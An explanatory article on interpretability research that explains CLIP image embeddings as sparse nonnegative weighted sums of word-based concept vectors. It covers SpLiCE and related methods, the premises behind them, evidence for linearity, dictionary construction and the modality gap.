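# Explaining an Image Embedding as a Sparse Weighted Sum of Concept Vectors

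## Image embeddings, concept vectors and weighted sums

Sparse concept decomposition explains how a vision model represents an image. The model turns the image into a long list of numbers that people cannot read. The method approximates this list by taking a few other lists of the same length, each representing a named concept such as "dog" or "beach", multiplying each by a weight, and adding the results. The concept names and weights serve as the explanation, with each weight showing how much its concept contributes. The method belongs to interpretability research, the branch of machine learning that studies what trained models compute. Most of the work on it concerns CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space.

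### Image embeddings and CLIP

A digital photograph is a list of numbers, three colour values for each pixel, but these values are poorly suited to comparing what pictures show. If the sun goes behind a cloud, nearly all the values in a photograph of a dog change, even though the dog is the same. An image encoder is a neural network that turns the pixels into a shorter list, the image embedding, so that pictures with similar content get similar lists. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) describes a leading version of the method. In its main experiments, an image embedding has 512 numbers, which can be thought of as the coordinates of an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. The coordinates have no names, practically all of them are nonzero for every picture, and the information about the dog is spread across many of them.

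A single embedding therefore tells a reader very little, and its use lies in comparison with others. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product (multiply the vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths means that only direction affects the value. Researchers working with CLIP generally rescale every embedding to length 1 first, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine similarity.

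CLIP comes from Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, who trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. A training step takes a batch of N images with their N captions and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, which fills a table of N × N entries. The N entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs and the remaining N² − N to mismatches. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the first and lower the second. With s_ij for the similarity of image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

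−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption among the N candidates. The number τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect that probability. A second loss has the same form but uses the probability of the correct image among the N images, given a caption.

Training the two encoders requires no class labels. To match pictures of dogs with captions about dogs, the encoders must map both to roughly the same direction, so after training the text embedding of "a photo of a dog" lies closer to the embeddings of dog photographs than to those of boat photographs. A classifier can therefore compute a text embedding t_k for each class k and assign an image with embedding z to the class with the highest cos(z, t_k). Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it involves no training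 on the task. The shared space also makes the decomposition easier, since the text encoder supplies a vector for any word or phrase without example images. But the match is imperfect because image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the space, a separation known as the modality gap, and a method that builds one out of the other has to allow for it.

### A dog on a beach

Take a small photograph of a dog on a beach, with image embedding z. A concept vector is a vector in the same space that stands for one concept; with CLIP, the text embedding of the word "dog" will do. The dictionary C is the full collection of concept vectors, written as the columns of a matrix: c_1 for "dog", c_2 for "beach" and so on, through 15,000 words and short phrases in the case of SpLiCE. Each concept vector c_j has a weight w_j, the number that multiplies it in the sum:

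z ≈ w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + … + w_mc_m, or in short z ≈ Cw

Here m is the number of concept vectors in the dictionary. The list of all the weights, w, is called the sparse code because nearly all of them are zero. The concepts with nonzero weights form the selected set, which here is "dog" and "beach". The sparsity level is the number of concepts in that set, here 2. The residual, z − Cw, is the part of the embedding that the weighted sum does not reproduce.

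Numbers help, even invented ones. Suppose that embeddings had three coordinates instead of 512 and that the dictionary held four concepts:

- z = (0.80, 0.48, 0.36)
- dog = (1, 0, 0)
- beach = (0, 1, 0)
- kitchen = (0, −0.8, 0.6)
- bicycle = (−0.6, 0, 0.8)

The image embedding and the four concept vectors all have length 1. The image embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with "dog", 0.48 with "beach", −0.17 with "kitchen" and −0.19 with "bicycle". Several weighted sums of the concept vectors are possible.

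| Sum | dog | beach | kitchen | bicycle | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Two concepts | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Three, with kitchen | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Three, with bicycle | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

The second row is the desired explanation. The last two rows reproduce z exactly, but they include "kitchen" or "bicycle", although the embedding points away from both. The third coordinate of z represents something that neither "dog" nor "beach" can supply, perhaps the lighting. The "kitchen" vector contains some of it, and a double weight on "beach" cancels the rest of the "kitchen" vector.

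This happens with any overcomplete dictionary, meaning one with more vectors than coordinates, if its vectors span the space. Infinitely many codes w then satisfy z = Cw exactly. With 15,000 concept vectors and only 512 coordinates, there is a lot of room for such solutions, so the equation alone can't determine a single explanation. Choosing one requires a penalty on each additional concept, and with that penalty the weighted sum only approximates z and leaves a residual.

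Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, write this trade as one quantity to minimise:

‖z − Cw‖² + λ‖w‖₀

The first term is the squared length of the residual. In the second, ‖w‖₀ counts the nonzero weights, and λ is the penalty for each additional concept. In the invented example, the total is 0.36 + λ for "dog" alone, 0.13 + 2λ for "dog" with "beach", and 3λ for each of the exact sums. The pair has the smallest total when λ is between about 0.13 and 0.23. Below that range, the exact sums with the kitchen or the bicycle tie for the smallest total, and somewhat above it, "dog" alone has the smallest. Nguyen and colleagues share the usual reading that the size of a weight indicates how important its concept is for representing the image.

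### Short and readable

The method is meant to produce short explanations. Bhalla and colleagues recommend roughly 10 to 30 concepts per image. They cite earlier research in which users understood explanations best with fewer than 32 concepts, and linguistic studies in which people described a thing by up to 20 properties. Both figures concern how much a person can take in or come up with, so they are a reason to want short sums but not evidence that an image embedding consists of 20 parts.

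The explanation is also meant to be readable, because every vector in the dictionary has a name before the calculation starts. A sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns its own dictionary from a model's internal activations, also writes each activation vector as a sum of a few elements, but those elements have no names. A person or a language model has to look at the inputs that activate each element and propose a label. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) warn in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* that such labels can be too simple or too broad.

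It is just as easy to produce an explanation that has readable names but is too long to read. For example, one could list the cosine similarity between the photograph and each of the 15,000 words. Bhalla and colleagues object to some earlier explanations of CLIP partly because those explanations scored an image against a whole set of concepts at once.

The sum that includes the kitchen is short and readable, with three entries named in plain English, but it is wrong about the picture. Shortness and readability describe only the form of an explanation, so a reader needs separate grounds for believing its content.

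### From signal processing to CLIP

The mathematics is older than its use on vision models. Orthogonal matching pursuit is a procedure that builds a sparse sum one vector at a time. *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI* (Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal, 2023) traces it to signal-processing work from 1993. Engineers have since used it to remove noise from images and increase their resolution. In neuroscience, Olshausen and Field asked in 1997 whether V1, the first visual area of the cortex, uses a sparse code over an overcomplete set of elements. The elements did not need names in either field. For example, a set of vectors works for removing noise if their weighted sum is close to the clean signal, whatever the vectors look like.

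In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors. To find the vector for a concept, they collect examples of the concept and examples without it, train a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two groups, and take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, obtained their vectors in much the same way, as Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in their review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*. Zhou, Sun and colleagues then took the new step of adding the vectors together.

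What Zhou and colleagues decomposed was a class, for instance "living room". The last layer of an image classifier scores class k by taking the dot product of the image's activation vector a with a class vector v_k and adding a constant b_k. They wrote the class vector as a weighted sum of concept vectors q_i with weights s_i, plus a residual r:

v_k = s_1q_1 + … + s_nq_n + r

Taking the dot product of both sides with a splits the score in the same way:

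v_k · a + b_k = s_1(q_1 · a) + … + s_n(q_n · a) + r · a + b_k

Each term s_i(q_i · a) is the contribution of one concept to the decision about one image. The weights are the same for every image that the network scores as a possible living room, but the contributions vary with a. Because a is an average over positions in the image, a heatmap can show where each contribution arises. The authors wanted few concepts, and they wanted only positive weights because people find a concept easier to understand than its negation. At each step, their procedure adds the concept that leaves the smallest residual while keeping the weights positive.

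In the living room example, "wall" contributes 24.8 per cent, "sofa" 9.3 per cent and "table" 6.25 per cent, while the unlabelled residual contributes 40.2 per cent. For a topiary garden, the largest named concept is "hedge" at 21 per cent, and the residual contributes 46 per cent. The named concepts also include "tail" and "sheep", perhaps because gardeners clip hedges into animal shapes. Reporting the residual alongside the named concepts is good practice, and here it shows that the named concepts account for little more than half of the decision.

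Building the dictionary took the most work. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of 660 objects and parts, using about 30,000 images in which people had outlined them pixel by pixel. The detectors' quality depended on the network that supplied the image features. Their mean average precision (maximum 1) was 0.625 with AlexNet, an early image network, and 0.804 with the deeper ResNet-50. Adding another concept would have required new outlines and a new detector.

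CLIP removed that burden. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used text embeddings as concept vectors and wrote a weighted sum for each image rather than for each class. Their algorithm, CLIP-IP-OMP, computes a text embedding for each concept relevant to a classification task, writes the image embedding as a sparse weighted sum of these text embeddings, and passes the weights to a linear classifier that predicts the class. The classifier receives only the weights, so its prediction is based on the same concepts that a user sees. For a photograph of a tiger, "black and white striped fur" and "prey animal" get positive weights, while "salty flavor" and "witch" get negative ones.

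A year later, SpLiCE explained the image embedding itself, without a task or a classifier. Its dictionary is a general vocabulary of frequent words and two-word phrases from image captions, and it forbids negative weights. Zhou and colleagues had already required few concepts and positive weights, so SpLiCE is new in applying both constraints to image embeddings, with a vocabulary meant to cover whatever CLIP might have learnt. The method needs only an embedding and a dictionary in the same space, and *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applies it to embeddings of geographic locations.

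Several successors appeared in 2026. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, return to classification, using concepts extracted from the image encoder. Nguyen and colleagues arrange the dictionary as a tree from general to specific. *SCoCCA* (2026) learns its concept vectors from paired images and texts, while *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposes directions in CLIP's own parameters. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) and Peirone and colleagues replace the separate calculation for every image with a structure learned once for the whole space.

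## Why an image embedding should be a short sum of concepts

Regression will fit a weighted sum of word vectors to any list of 512 numbers, even one unrelated to words. The sum explains an image embedding only if the encoder produces something close to such a sum. Bhalla and colleagues argue that the encoder should, using four premises in their main text and a fifth that appears only in the appendix.

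### Five premises and a proof

The argument begins with an idealised account of how photographs and captions come about. There are k possible concepts, and a list ω gives the strength of each one in a scene: zero if the concept is absent, a positive number if it is present. A second list, ε, covers everything else that affects the photograph or the caption, such as the camera angle, the lighting or the choice between two synonyms. Write F(ω, ε) for the image embedding of the photograph and G(ω, ε) for the text embedding of the caption. The premises are then:

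1. Few concepts. At most α entries of ω are nonzero, and α is much smaller than k.
2. Nothing but concepts. Changing ε leaves F and G unchanged, so both depend on ω alone.
3. Linearity. F and G are linear in ω: doubling a concept's strength doubles its contribution, and the contributions of different concepts add up.
4. Agreement. A photograph and a caption with the same ω have the same embedding, F(ω) = G(ω).
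5. Single words. The text vector for concept i on its own is the embedding of the word for it, c_i.

The proof needs one more symbol. Let e_i be the list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, which describes a scene containing concept i and nothing else. Any ω is then a sum of such lists, and the proof runs as follows:

- z = F(ω, ε), by definition
- = F(ω), because the encoder keeps nothing but concepts
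- = F(ω_1e_1 + … + ω_ke_k), which only rewrites ω
- = ω_1F(e_1) + … + ω_kF(e_k), by linearity
- = ω_1G(e_1) + … + ω_kG(e_k), by agreement
- = ω_1c_1 + … + ω_kc_k, because single words supply the text vectors

Since the scene contains few concepts, at most α of these terms are nonzero. The weights w are the strengths ω, so none is negative. For the dog on the beach, only two terms are nonzero, and z is the strength of the dog times c_dog plus the strength of the beach times c_beach.

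Bhalla and colleagues offer the premises as sufficient conditions and do not claim that they hold exactly. If a premise fails, a short sum may still exist, but the proof no longer gives a reason to expect one. The proof also shows only that a short sum exists, so a different short sum that includes the concept "kitchen" might fit equally well.

### What the picture contains and what the encoder keeps

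Bhalla and colleagues justify the first premise by arguing that real-world images rarely have complex content. How true this is depends on the list of possible concepts. A photograph of a dog is also a photograph of an animal, a pet, fur, a tail and four legs. If the list has an entry for each of these, the number of concepts present grows even though the scene is no more complicated. So a sparse ω needs a list whose concepts overlap little, but frequent caption words overlap a lot.

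Crowded scenes cause a different problem, because each concept contributes less to the embedding as more are added. Suppose that an embedding is the sum of n equally strong concept vectors at right angles to one another, rescaled to length 1. Its cosine similarity with each of them is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two concepts and 0.35 for eight. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) tests for this effect in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, by averaging the similarity between each image and the labels of all the objects in it. The more objects an image contains, the farther its embedding lies from any one label. Beyond six to eight objects, the embeddings of random noise images are about as close to the labels as the photograph's own embedding is. This is roughly what addition predicts, so it counts in favour of linearity, but it also means that a single object in a busy street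 has only a weak effect on the embedding. A typical SpLiCE explanation contains 10 to 30 concepts. Some of them describe the scene or the style of the photograph, but that range is still well above the six to eight objects beyond which single objects are hard to detect.

CLIP's training gives the second premise some support. Two photographs of the same dog from different angles tend to get similar captions, so recording the angle does little to help an encoder match images with captions. But captions do mention some things that Bhalla and colleagues class as incidental. They give camera orientation and lighting as examples, yet their method returns "macro shot" for one photograph and "blackandwhite bw" for another. It may be more accurate to say that the encoder keeps whatever captions tend to mention. It also keeps some information that captions tend to leave out, which Bhalla and colleagues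 blame when their sums reproduce the embeddings poorly.

### Why concepts might add up

Bhalla and colleagues consider linearity the most critical premise. It is closely related to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent many concepts as directions in their representation space. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Embeddings of length 1 can't be strictly linear, because doubling the strength of every concept would have to double the embedding's length. At best, the embedding is linear before it is rescaled to length 1, which changes only the length of the sum.

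There is a theoretical reason to expect an image embedding to be something like a sum of concept vectors. CLIP's training images include many cats on people and very few people on cats, but the query "a photo of a person" has to work for both. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what arrangement of embeddings would allow this. They consider linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on a sample of the possible concept combinations, for example just over half of them. They require that a classifier trained on any such sample classify every combination correctly, and that classifiers trained on different samples assign the same probabilities.

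If each concept is either present or absent, these demands force a definite form on the embedding. Each concept i has one vector for its presence, p_i, and one for its absence, a_i, and the embedding is the sum of whichever applies. Collecting the absence vectors in one place gives

z = (a_1 + … + a_k) + the sum of (p_i − a_i) over the concepts that are present

The bracketed term at the front is the same for every image, so image embeddings differ only in the sum, which has one vector for each concept in the picture. Roughly, adding a cat must shift the embedding by the same vector whatever else is in the picture. Otherwise, classifiers trained on different samples would put the boundary for "cat" in different places. The vectors for different concepts must also be at right angles to each other.

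However, the result is conditional, and CLIP does not meet the condition because it often fails on unusual combinations of familiar things. The concept vectors in a large vocabulary also can't all be perpendicular to each other, since a space with 512 coordinates has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. Measurements on CLIP, the similar model SigLIP, and DINO, a vision model trained without captions, partly showed the predicted structure, and models with more of it did better on unseen combinations. It is therefore reasonable to expect a good encoder to be approximately linear, but the size of the error remains an open question.

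### Two photographs on one canvas

To test linearity directly, Bhalla and colleagues placed one image in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right quarter. They embedded the two images as z_a and z_b and the canvas as z_ab, then found the weights that bring w_az_a + w_bz_b closest to z_ab. Across three image datasets, the average weights lay between 0.42 and 0.48, and the cosine similarity between the fitted sum and z_ab was about 0.76. For text, they appended one caption to another. The weights were 0.59 for the first caption and 0.47 for the second, with a cosine similarity of 0.88. They conclude that the embedding of a combination is approximately the average of the embeddings of its two parts, and call this preliminary evidence for linearity.

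The near-equal weights are weak evidence that the encoder adds up concepts. The two images are the same size on the canvas and have similar roles, so we would expect their average weights to be similar even with a thoroughly nonlinear encoder. The captions are more informative because their weights differ. The first caption seems to get more weight than the second, although the weights vary a lot from pair to pair (standard deviation 0.12). An encoder that only added up concepts would ignore the order of the captions.

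If z_ab has length 1, a cosine of 0.76 leaves a residual of length √(1 − 0.76²), or about 0.65. The sum misses about 42 per cent of the squared length, even though it uses the embeddings of the actual images on the canvas and fits new weights for every pair. For captions the residual is about 0.47. Still, 0.76 is far above chance. Bhalla and colleagues put the average cosine similarity between two photographs at around 0.3. An embedding with a similarity of 0.3 to each of two unrelated photographs would get weights of about 0.23 and a cosine of only 0.37. So the encoder does something like addition when two pictures sit side by side. The test does not cover two concepts that share one scene, such as a dog standing on a beach.

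Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, ran a more demanding test, giving each object one fixed vector instead of fitting weights to each pair. An object's vector was the average embedding of all the scenes containing it, and they predicted the embedding of a two-object scene by adding the two objects' vectors. On computer-rendered scenes, the sums explained 75 per cent of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings, against 47 per cent for a random baseline. For text, the figures were 90 and 47 per cent. Giving each object a separate vector for each position raised the image figure to 84 per cent, so an object's contribution depends somewhat on its position. DINOv2 did about as well as CLIP, which suggests that the additive structure does not depend on training with captions.

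Uselis and colleagues also edited scene embeddings by subtracting the vector of one object and adding the vector of another, such as the same object in a different colour. On CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with simple solids, the edited embeddings reached a retrieval accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00. This is the best evidence for linearity so far, but it concerns the vectors of whole objects such as "red cube", while a dictionary of words mostly contains separate concepts such as "red" and "cube".

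### A dog chasing a cat

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A photograph of a dog chasing a cat and one of a cat chasing a dog both contain a dog, a cat and a chase, so ω is the same for both, and the five premises imply that the two photographs have the same embedding. A dictionary entry for the whole event would separate them, but "dog chasing cat" has three words and entries in the SpLiCE dictionary have at most two.

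CLIP's image embeddings partly behave like sums of concepts. In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that vision-language models act much like bags of words, registering which things occur but often missing how they go together. Later work has narrowed this claim. As of 2026, Uselis and colleagues report that a simple classifier can recover which colour belongs to which shape, known as binding, from CLIP's image embeddings alone or its text embeddings alone. The failure appears when CLIP compares an image with a caption. A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere matches the caption "a blue cube and a red sphere" about as well as it matches the correct one.

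Both findings make sense if the vector for "red cube" is close to the sum of "red" and "cube" but not equal to it. If they were equal, a red cube and a blue sphere would have the same total as a blue cube and a red sphere, and no classifier could distinguish them. The information about binding must therefore be in the difference between the combination's vector and the sum of its concepts. Uselis and colleagues find that CLIP forms this difference separately for different combinations, in effect memorising them, which makes it hard for the image and text encoders to produce the same result. SpLiCE explains image embeddings with text vectors, so it relies on the match between the two encoders, where this information gets lost. A reader who sees "dog", "cat" and "chasing" in the explanation can't tell which animal is chasing the other, even if the image embedding contains that information.

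Better encoders may not fit the third premise any better. Uselis and colleagues trained small models from scratch on synthetic scenes and found that, with enough variety in the training data, the models learnt to bind colours and shapes in combinations absent from that data, using multiplicative interactions between concepts. The embedding from such an encoder would still be a sum over objects, but less linear in single concepts than the premise requires.

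### One direction or a cone of directions

Linearity also gives each concept a single fixed vector. A larger weight on "dog" makes its contribution longer without changing its direction. Poodles and greyhounds are both dogs, but their embeddings differ. Under the five premises, the difference must come from other concepts in the list, since the encoder doesn't represent incidental details.

Li, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, represent each concept with several vectors instead of one. They write the embedding as a sum of components, z ≈ v_1 + … + v_S, one for each of S concepts. Each component is a weighted sum of its concept's vectors, with weights that are never negative. The possible sums for a concept form a cone, so the component for "animal" may point anywhere inside the animal cone. The method learns the vectors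 from images that people have labelled with broad concepts, and it uses between 5 and 20 vectors per concept. With too few vectors, the components collapse into one another, and with too many, some vectors become redundant.

To test the cones, Li and colleagues took a query image containing, say, a dog, kept only its "animal" component and searched for similar images. A result counted as correct only if it also contained a dog, and the method was not trained on that label. On COCO, with Bhalla and colleagues' main CLIP size, the score for the first 20 results (maximum 1) was 0.671 with the whole embedding and 0.742 with the cone component. For SpLiCE, sorting its words under the nearest broad concept and keeping only the relevant group gave 0.538. So the cone preserves within-concept differences that SpLiCE's selected words tend to lose.

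The comparison gives SLiCC an advantage, because it learned from 20,000 labelled training images, while SpLiCE uses no labels. When Li and colleagues replaced the human labels with labels predicted by CLIP, the score fell to 0.673, almost the same as with the whole embedding. They also report that the vectors within one concept are nearly at right angles to each other. This is weaker evidence against a single direction per concept than it seems, because they attribute the angles partly to the training, which always allows vectors of the same concept to occur together and so encourages them to spread out.

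*IP-Composer* (2025) similarly treats a concept as a whole subspace, but for image generation. A language model describes many variants of the concept, and the CLIP embeddings of those descriptions span the subspace. Unlike a cone, a subspace allows negative weights. In a second version of SLiCC, built as an autoencoder, allowing negative weights lowered the COCO score from 0.765 to 0.646, so the restriction to a cone seems to matter.

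A large vocabulary can partly imitate a cone. The curly-coated retriever has no entry in SpLiCE's vocabulary, so SpLiCE returns "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which together describe the animal well. But one dog then takes up three places in a short list, and no single weight measures how strongly "dog" is present.

### Testing for preferred directions

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, developed a statistical test of the more basic question of whether CLIP embeddings favour any particular directions at all. They collect the embeddings of many images, extract the main directions of variation and rescale these to equal variance, so that a cloud of points that is only stretched does not count as structured. The null hypothesis is that the rescaled points are distributed the same way in every direction. To simulate this, they apply a separate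 random rotation to each image's point, compute a test statistic and repeat the procedure many times. If the statistic for the real data lies far outside the resulting range, the embeddings have preferred directions.

They use two statistics, kurtosis and the Varimax statistic. Kurtosis is high when most images have values near zero along a direction and a few have very large ones. They use the Varimax statistic to find the rotation of the axes that concentrates the values most strongly in this way. Both suit the purpose because the first and third premises imply this pattern. For example, most photographs contain no dog, so most should have values near zero along a "dog" direction.

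For ImageNet photographs, both statistics lay far outside the range expected without structure. Images of pure noise, passed through the same encoder, gave p-values of 0.62 and 0.81, and random vectors not produced by CLIP gave 0.55 and 0.60. The structure therefore comes from the photographs and not from the encoder alone. But the null hypothesis is easy to reject. Zhao and colleagues show that a cloud of points with just two clusters has a preferred direction, so the test can't establish that there are thousands of such directions or that they correspond to words. It also doesn't account for structured noise.

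They then extracted the directions, using the Varimax rotation to find a set at right angles and attaching text descriptions afterwards. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background misleads classifiers about the type of bird, they removed the background directions from a set of 50. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 38.1 to 60.7 per cent. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 directions gave only 39.0 per cent, so the gain came from the removal. If the contributions of bird and background add up, we would expect to be able to subtract the background without destroying the bird. The gain was much smaller on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, where accuracy on the hardest group rose from 74.2 to 75.1 per cent.

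### Whether words supply the vectors

Even perfect linearity would only make the embedding a sum of image vectors, F(e_i). The last two premises replace these vectors with word embeddings. Agreement does not hold as stated because of the modality gap. The average cosine similarity is around 0.3 within each modality but close to zero between images and captions. Bhalla and colleagues compensate by centring both the image and the text embeddings.

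Centring shifts all embeddings of one kind together, so it can't repair a mismatch that varies from object to object. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) reports that text vectors for single objects, such as "large red rubber sphere", were very good at finding images with the right attributes. But when the search used the average of several such vectors to find a whole scene, recall at ten (the share of correct results that appear in the first ten) was only 0.094, compared with 0.230 for ordinary CLIP search. This result does not carry over directly to SpLiCE, because an average gives every object the same weight, whereas a regression can adjust the weights. Still, it is a reason not to assume that text vectors add up to an image just because image vectors do.

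The single-word premise is a problem when a word has several meanings or when a thing takes several words to describe. For ImageNet photographs of face powder, one of the most frequent concepts is "benefit", a cosmetics brand. A reader who doesn't know the brand will take it for the ordinary noun. Bhalla and colleagues found that one or two words often fail to describe an animal species, such as the red-breasted merganser, and that adding the class names to the dictionary improved accuracy.

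Zhao and colleagues formalize this worry in a theorem about fixed vocabularies. If the true concept vectors lie at least a distance δ from every weighted sum of the dictionary vectors, the total reconstruction error over a set of images is at least σδ, where σ measures how much the weakest true concept varies across the images. They present this as a risk for SpLiCE, but the theorem allows sums of any number of dictionary vectors, with positive or negative weights. SpLiCE's dictionary has 15,000 vectors in a space of 512 dimensions, so it almost certainly spans the whole space. If it does, δ is zero and so is the theorem's lower bound on the error. SpLiCE's reconstruction error must then come from allowing only a few words and no negative weights.

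## Choosing the concept vectors

An explanation can only include concepts that are in the dictionary. Whoever builds the dictionary has to decide which words to include, how to make their text vectors comparable with image embeddings, and whether to allow negative weights. Another option is to learn the vectors from data and look for names afterwards.

### Words from captions

The captions behind SpLiCE's general vocabulary come from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web images with accompanying text, which Bhalla and colleagues describe as the training data of most CLIP variants. The construction has four steps:

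1. Discard samples that are not safe for work, and count the words and two-word phrases in the remaining captions.
2. Thin out near-duplicates until no two text embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.9.
3. Drop every two-word phrase whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average of its two words.
4. Keep the 10,000 most frequent single words and the 5,000 most frequent two-word phrases.

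The third step tests whether a phrase's vector is close to a linear combination of its words' vectors. If the vector for "red car" lies almost exactly between those for "red" and "car", the regression can build it from the two words, so the phrase is redundant. "Birthday party" is in the dictionary, presumably because its vector differs enough from the average of those for "birthday" and "party".

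The dictionary also contains entries that no human editor would choose, such as "blackandwhite bw" and "last post". Bhalla and colleagues consider the lack of an editor an advantage, because explanations can expose associations that an editor would leave out. For example, "doll", which a hand-made list of clothing terms would probably omit, is the seventh most common concept for ImageNet photographs of kimonos, although every photograph shows a real person. They attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in its training captions.

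Selecting by frequency excludes rare words from the dictionary, even those for things that CLIP represents well. The source of the captions seems to matter less, since 10,000 words chosen the same way from COCO's captions gave almost the same results.

### Words for a task

CLIP-IP-OMP uses concepts chosen for the classes it has to tell apart. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reused concept lists from an earlier project, in which researchers asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class in a dataset. The answers can be any length, so the ImageNet list contains "black and white striped fur", which SpLiCE would have to build from shorter concepts. A list for birds can name the beaks and wing patterns that distinguish one species from another.

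Some of the facts GPT-3 wrote about the classes, such as "salty flavor", can't be seen in a photograph. For a photograph of an aircraft carrier, CLIP-IP-OMP gives a large weight to "originated in Sussex, England", which GPT-3 presumably wrote for the Sussex spaniel, another ImageNet class. The classifier's coefficient for this concept is very small, so the prediction hardly depends on it, but a reader of the explanation still sees the large weight.

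A task-specific list can also miss unexpected content in an embedding. If every concept for a bird classifier describes birds, no explanation can mention the lake behind the bird, even if the embedding contains it. Because every entry relates to some class, the selected concepts tend to sound relevant even when the fit is poor. SpLiCE's general vocabulary is less prone to these problems. It also gave better reconstructions and zero-shot accuracy than GPT-3 concepts when Bhalla and colleagues swapped one for the other.

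### A bird without a word

When the dictionary has no word for what an image shows, the regression fits the embedding with nearby words, and its output doesn't indicate that a word is missing. SpLiCE's dictionary, for example, doesn't include the name of the red-breasted merganser, a diving duck.

Suppose that a dictionary contains "duck" and "red" but not "red-breasted merganser", and that a photograph's embedding equals the vector for the missing name. Suppose also that this embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with "duck" and 0.3 with "red", and that "duck" and "red" are at right angles. The best weights are 0.8 and 0.3, and the residual has length 0.52. If the dictionary contained the bird's name, a single weight of 1 would reproduce the embedding exactly. A reader who sees only "duck" and "red" might instead imagine a mallard beside a red barn. The large residual is a warning sign,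 but it can have many causes, so it doesn't identify the missing name.

*SCoCCA* also adds the class names to the vocabulary when it uses SpLiCE for comparison. This only works for someone who already knows which words are missing, and each addition makes the general vocabulary a little more task-specific.

### Why text vectors do not add up to an image

Even a complete vocabulary would not be enough, because of the modality gap. Image embeddings share a component that text embeddings lack, and vice versa. A simplified example has four perpendicular directions: I, which all images share; T, which all texts share; d, for dogs; and h, for witches.

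- photograph of a dog = 0.8I + 0.6d
- text vector for "dog" = 0.8T + 0.6d
- text vector for "witch" = 0.8T + 0.6h

The photograph and the word "dog" have the same content, but their cosine similarity is only 0.36. The best weight for "dog" is also 0.36, which leaves a residual of length 0.93. Adding more words does not help, because no word contains I and every positive weight adds more of T, which the photograph lacks.

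Removing the shared components before the regression fixes this problem. In the example, the average image embedding is 0.8I and the average text embedding is 0.8T, provided that the contents average to zero. Subtracting these averages leaves 0.6d for both the photograph and the word "dog". The two vectors are identical after rescaling to length 1, so a weight of 1 on "dog" leaves no residual.

SpLiCE does the same with real embeddings. Write σ(v) for a vector v rescaled to length 1. The procedure is:

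1. Average the embeddings of COCO's training photographs to get the image mean, μ_img, and average the text embeddings of the whole dictionary to get the concept mean, μ_con.
2. Replace the image embedding z with σ(z − μ_img).
3. Replace each concept vector c_j with σ(c_j − μ_con).
4. Find a few nonnegative weights w for which Cw is close to the new z.
5. Compute σ(σ(Cw) + μ_img), which puts the sum back among the ordinary image embeddings.

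The explanation is complete after the fourth step. The fifth step is for people who want to use the sum in place of the original embedding, for example to compare it with the text vector t_k of each class. It only approximately reverses the second step, because the rescaling in that step discards the length of the centred vector, but the loss is small. If the average cosine similarity between images is 0.3, a perfect fit in the fourth step would typically produce a vector whose cosine similarity to the original is about 0.997.

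Centring a set of vectors by subtracting their mean brings their average cosine similarity to about zero, whatever the vectors represent. Bhalla and colleagues found averages of zero between images, between texts, and between images and texts after centring, and they take this as a sign that the two modalities are aligned. But these averages can't show that the image of a dog now points the same way as the word "dog". The better evidence is that SpLiCE did worse on all of their measures without centring.

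### What the image mean contains

Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the image mean to check whether subtracting it removes something that belongs in the explanation. The decomposition selected "closeup", "flickr" and "posed" with the original concept vectors, and "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post" with the centred ones. Flickr is the photo-sharing site that supplied COCO's photographs. Because these words mostly describe photographs in general, Bhalla and colleagues conclude that centring removes information about the modality but keeps the content that distinguishes one image from another.

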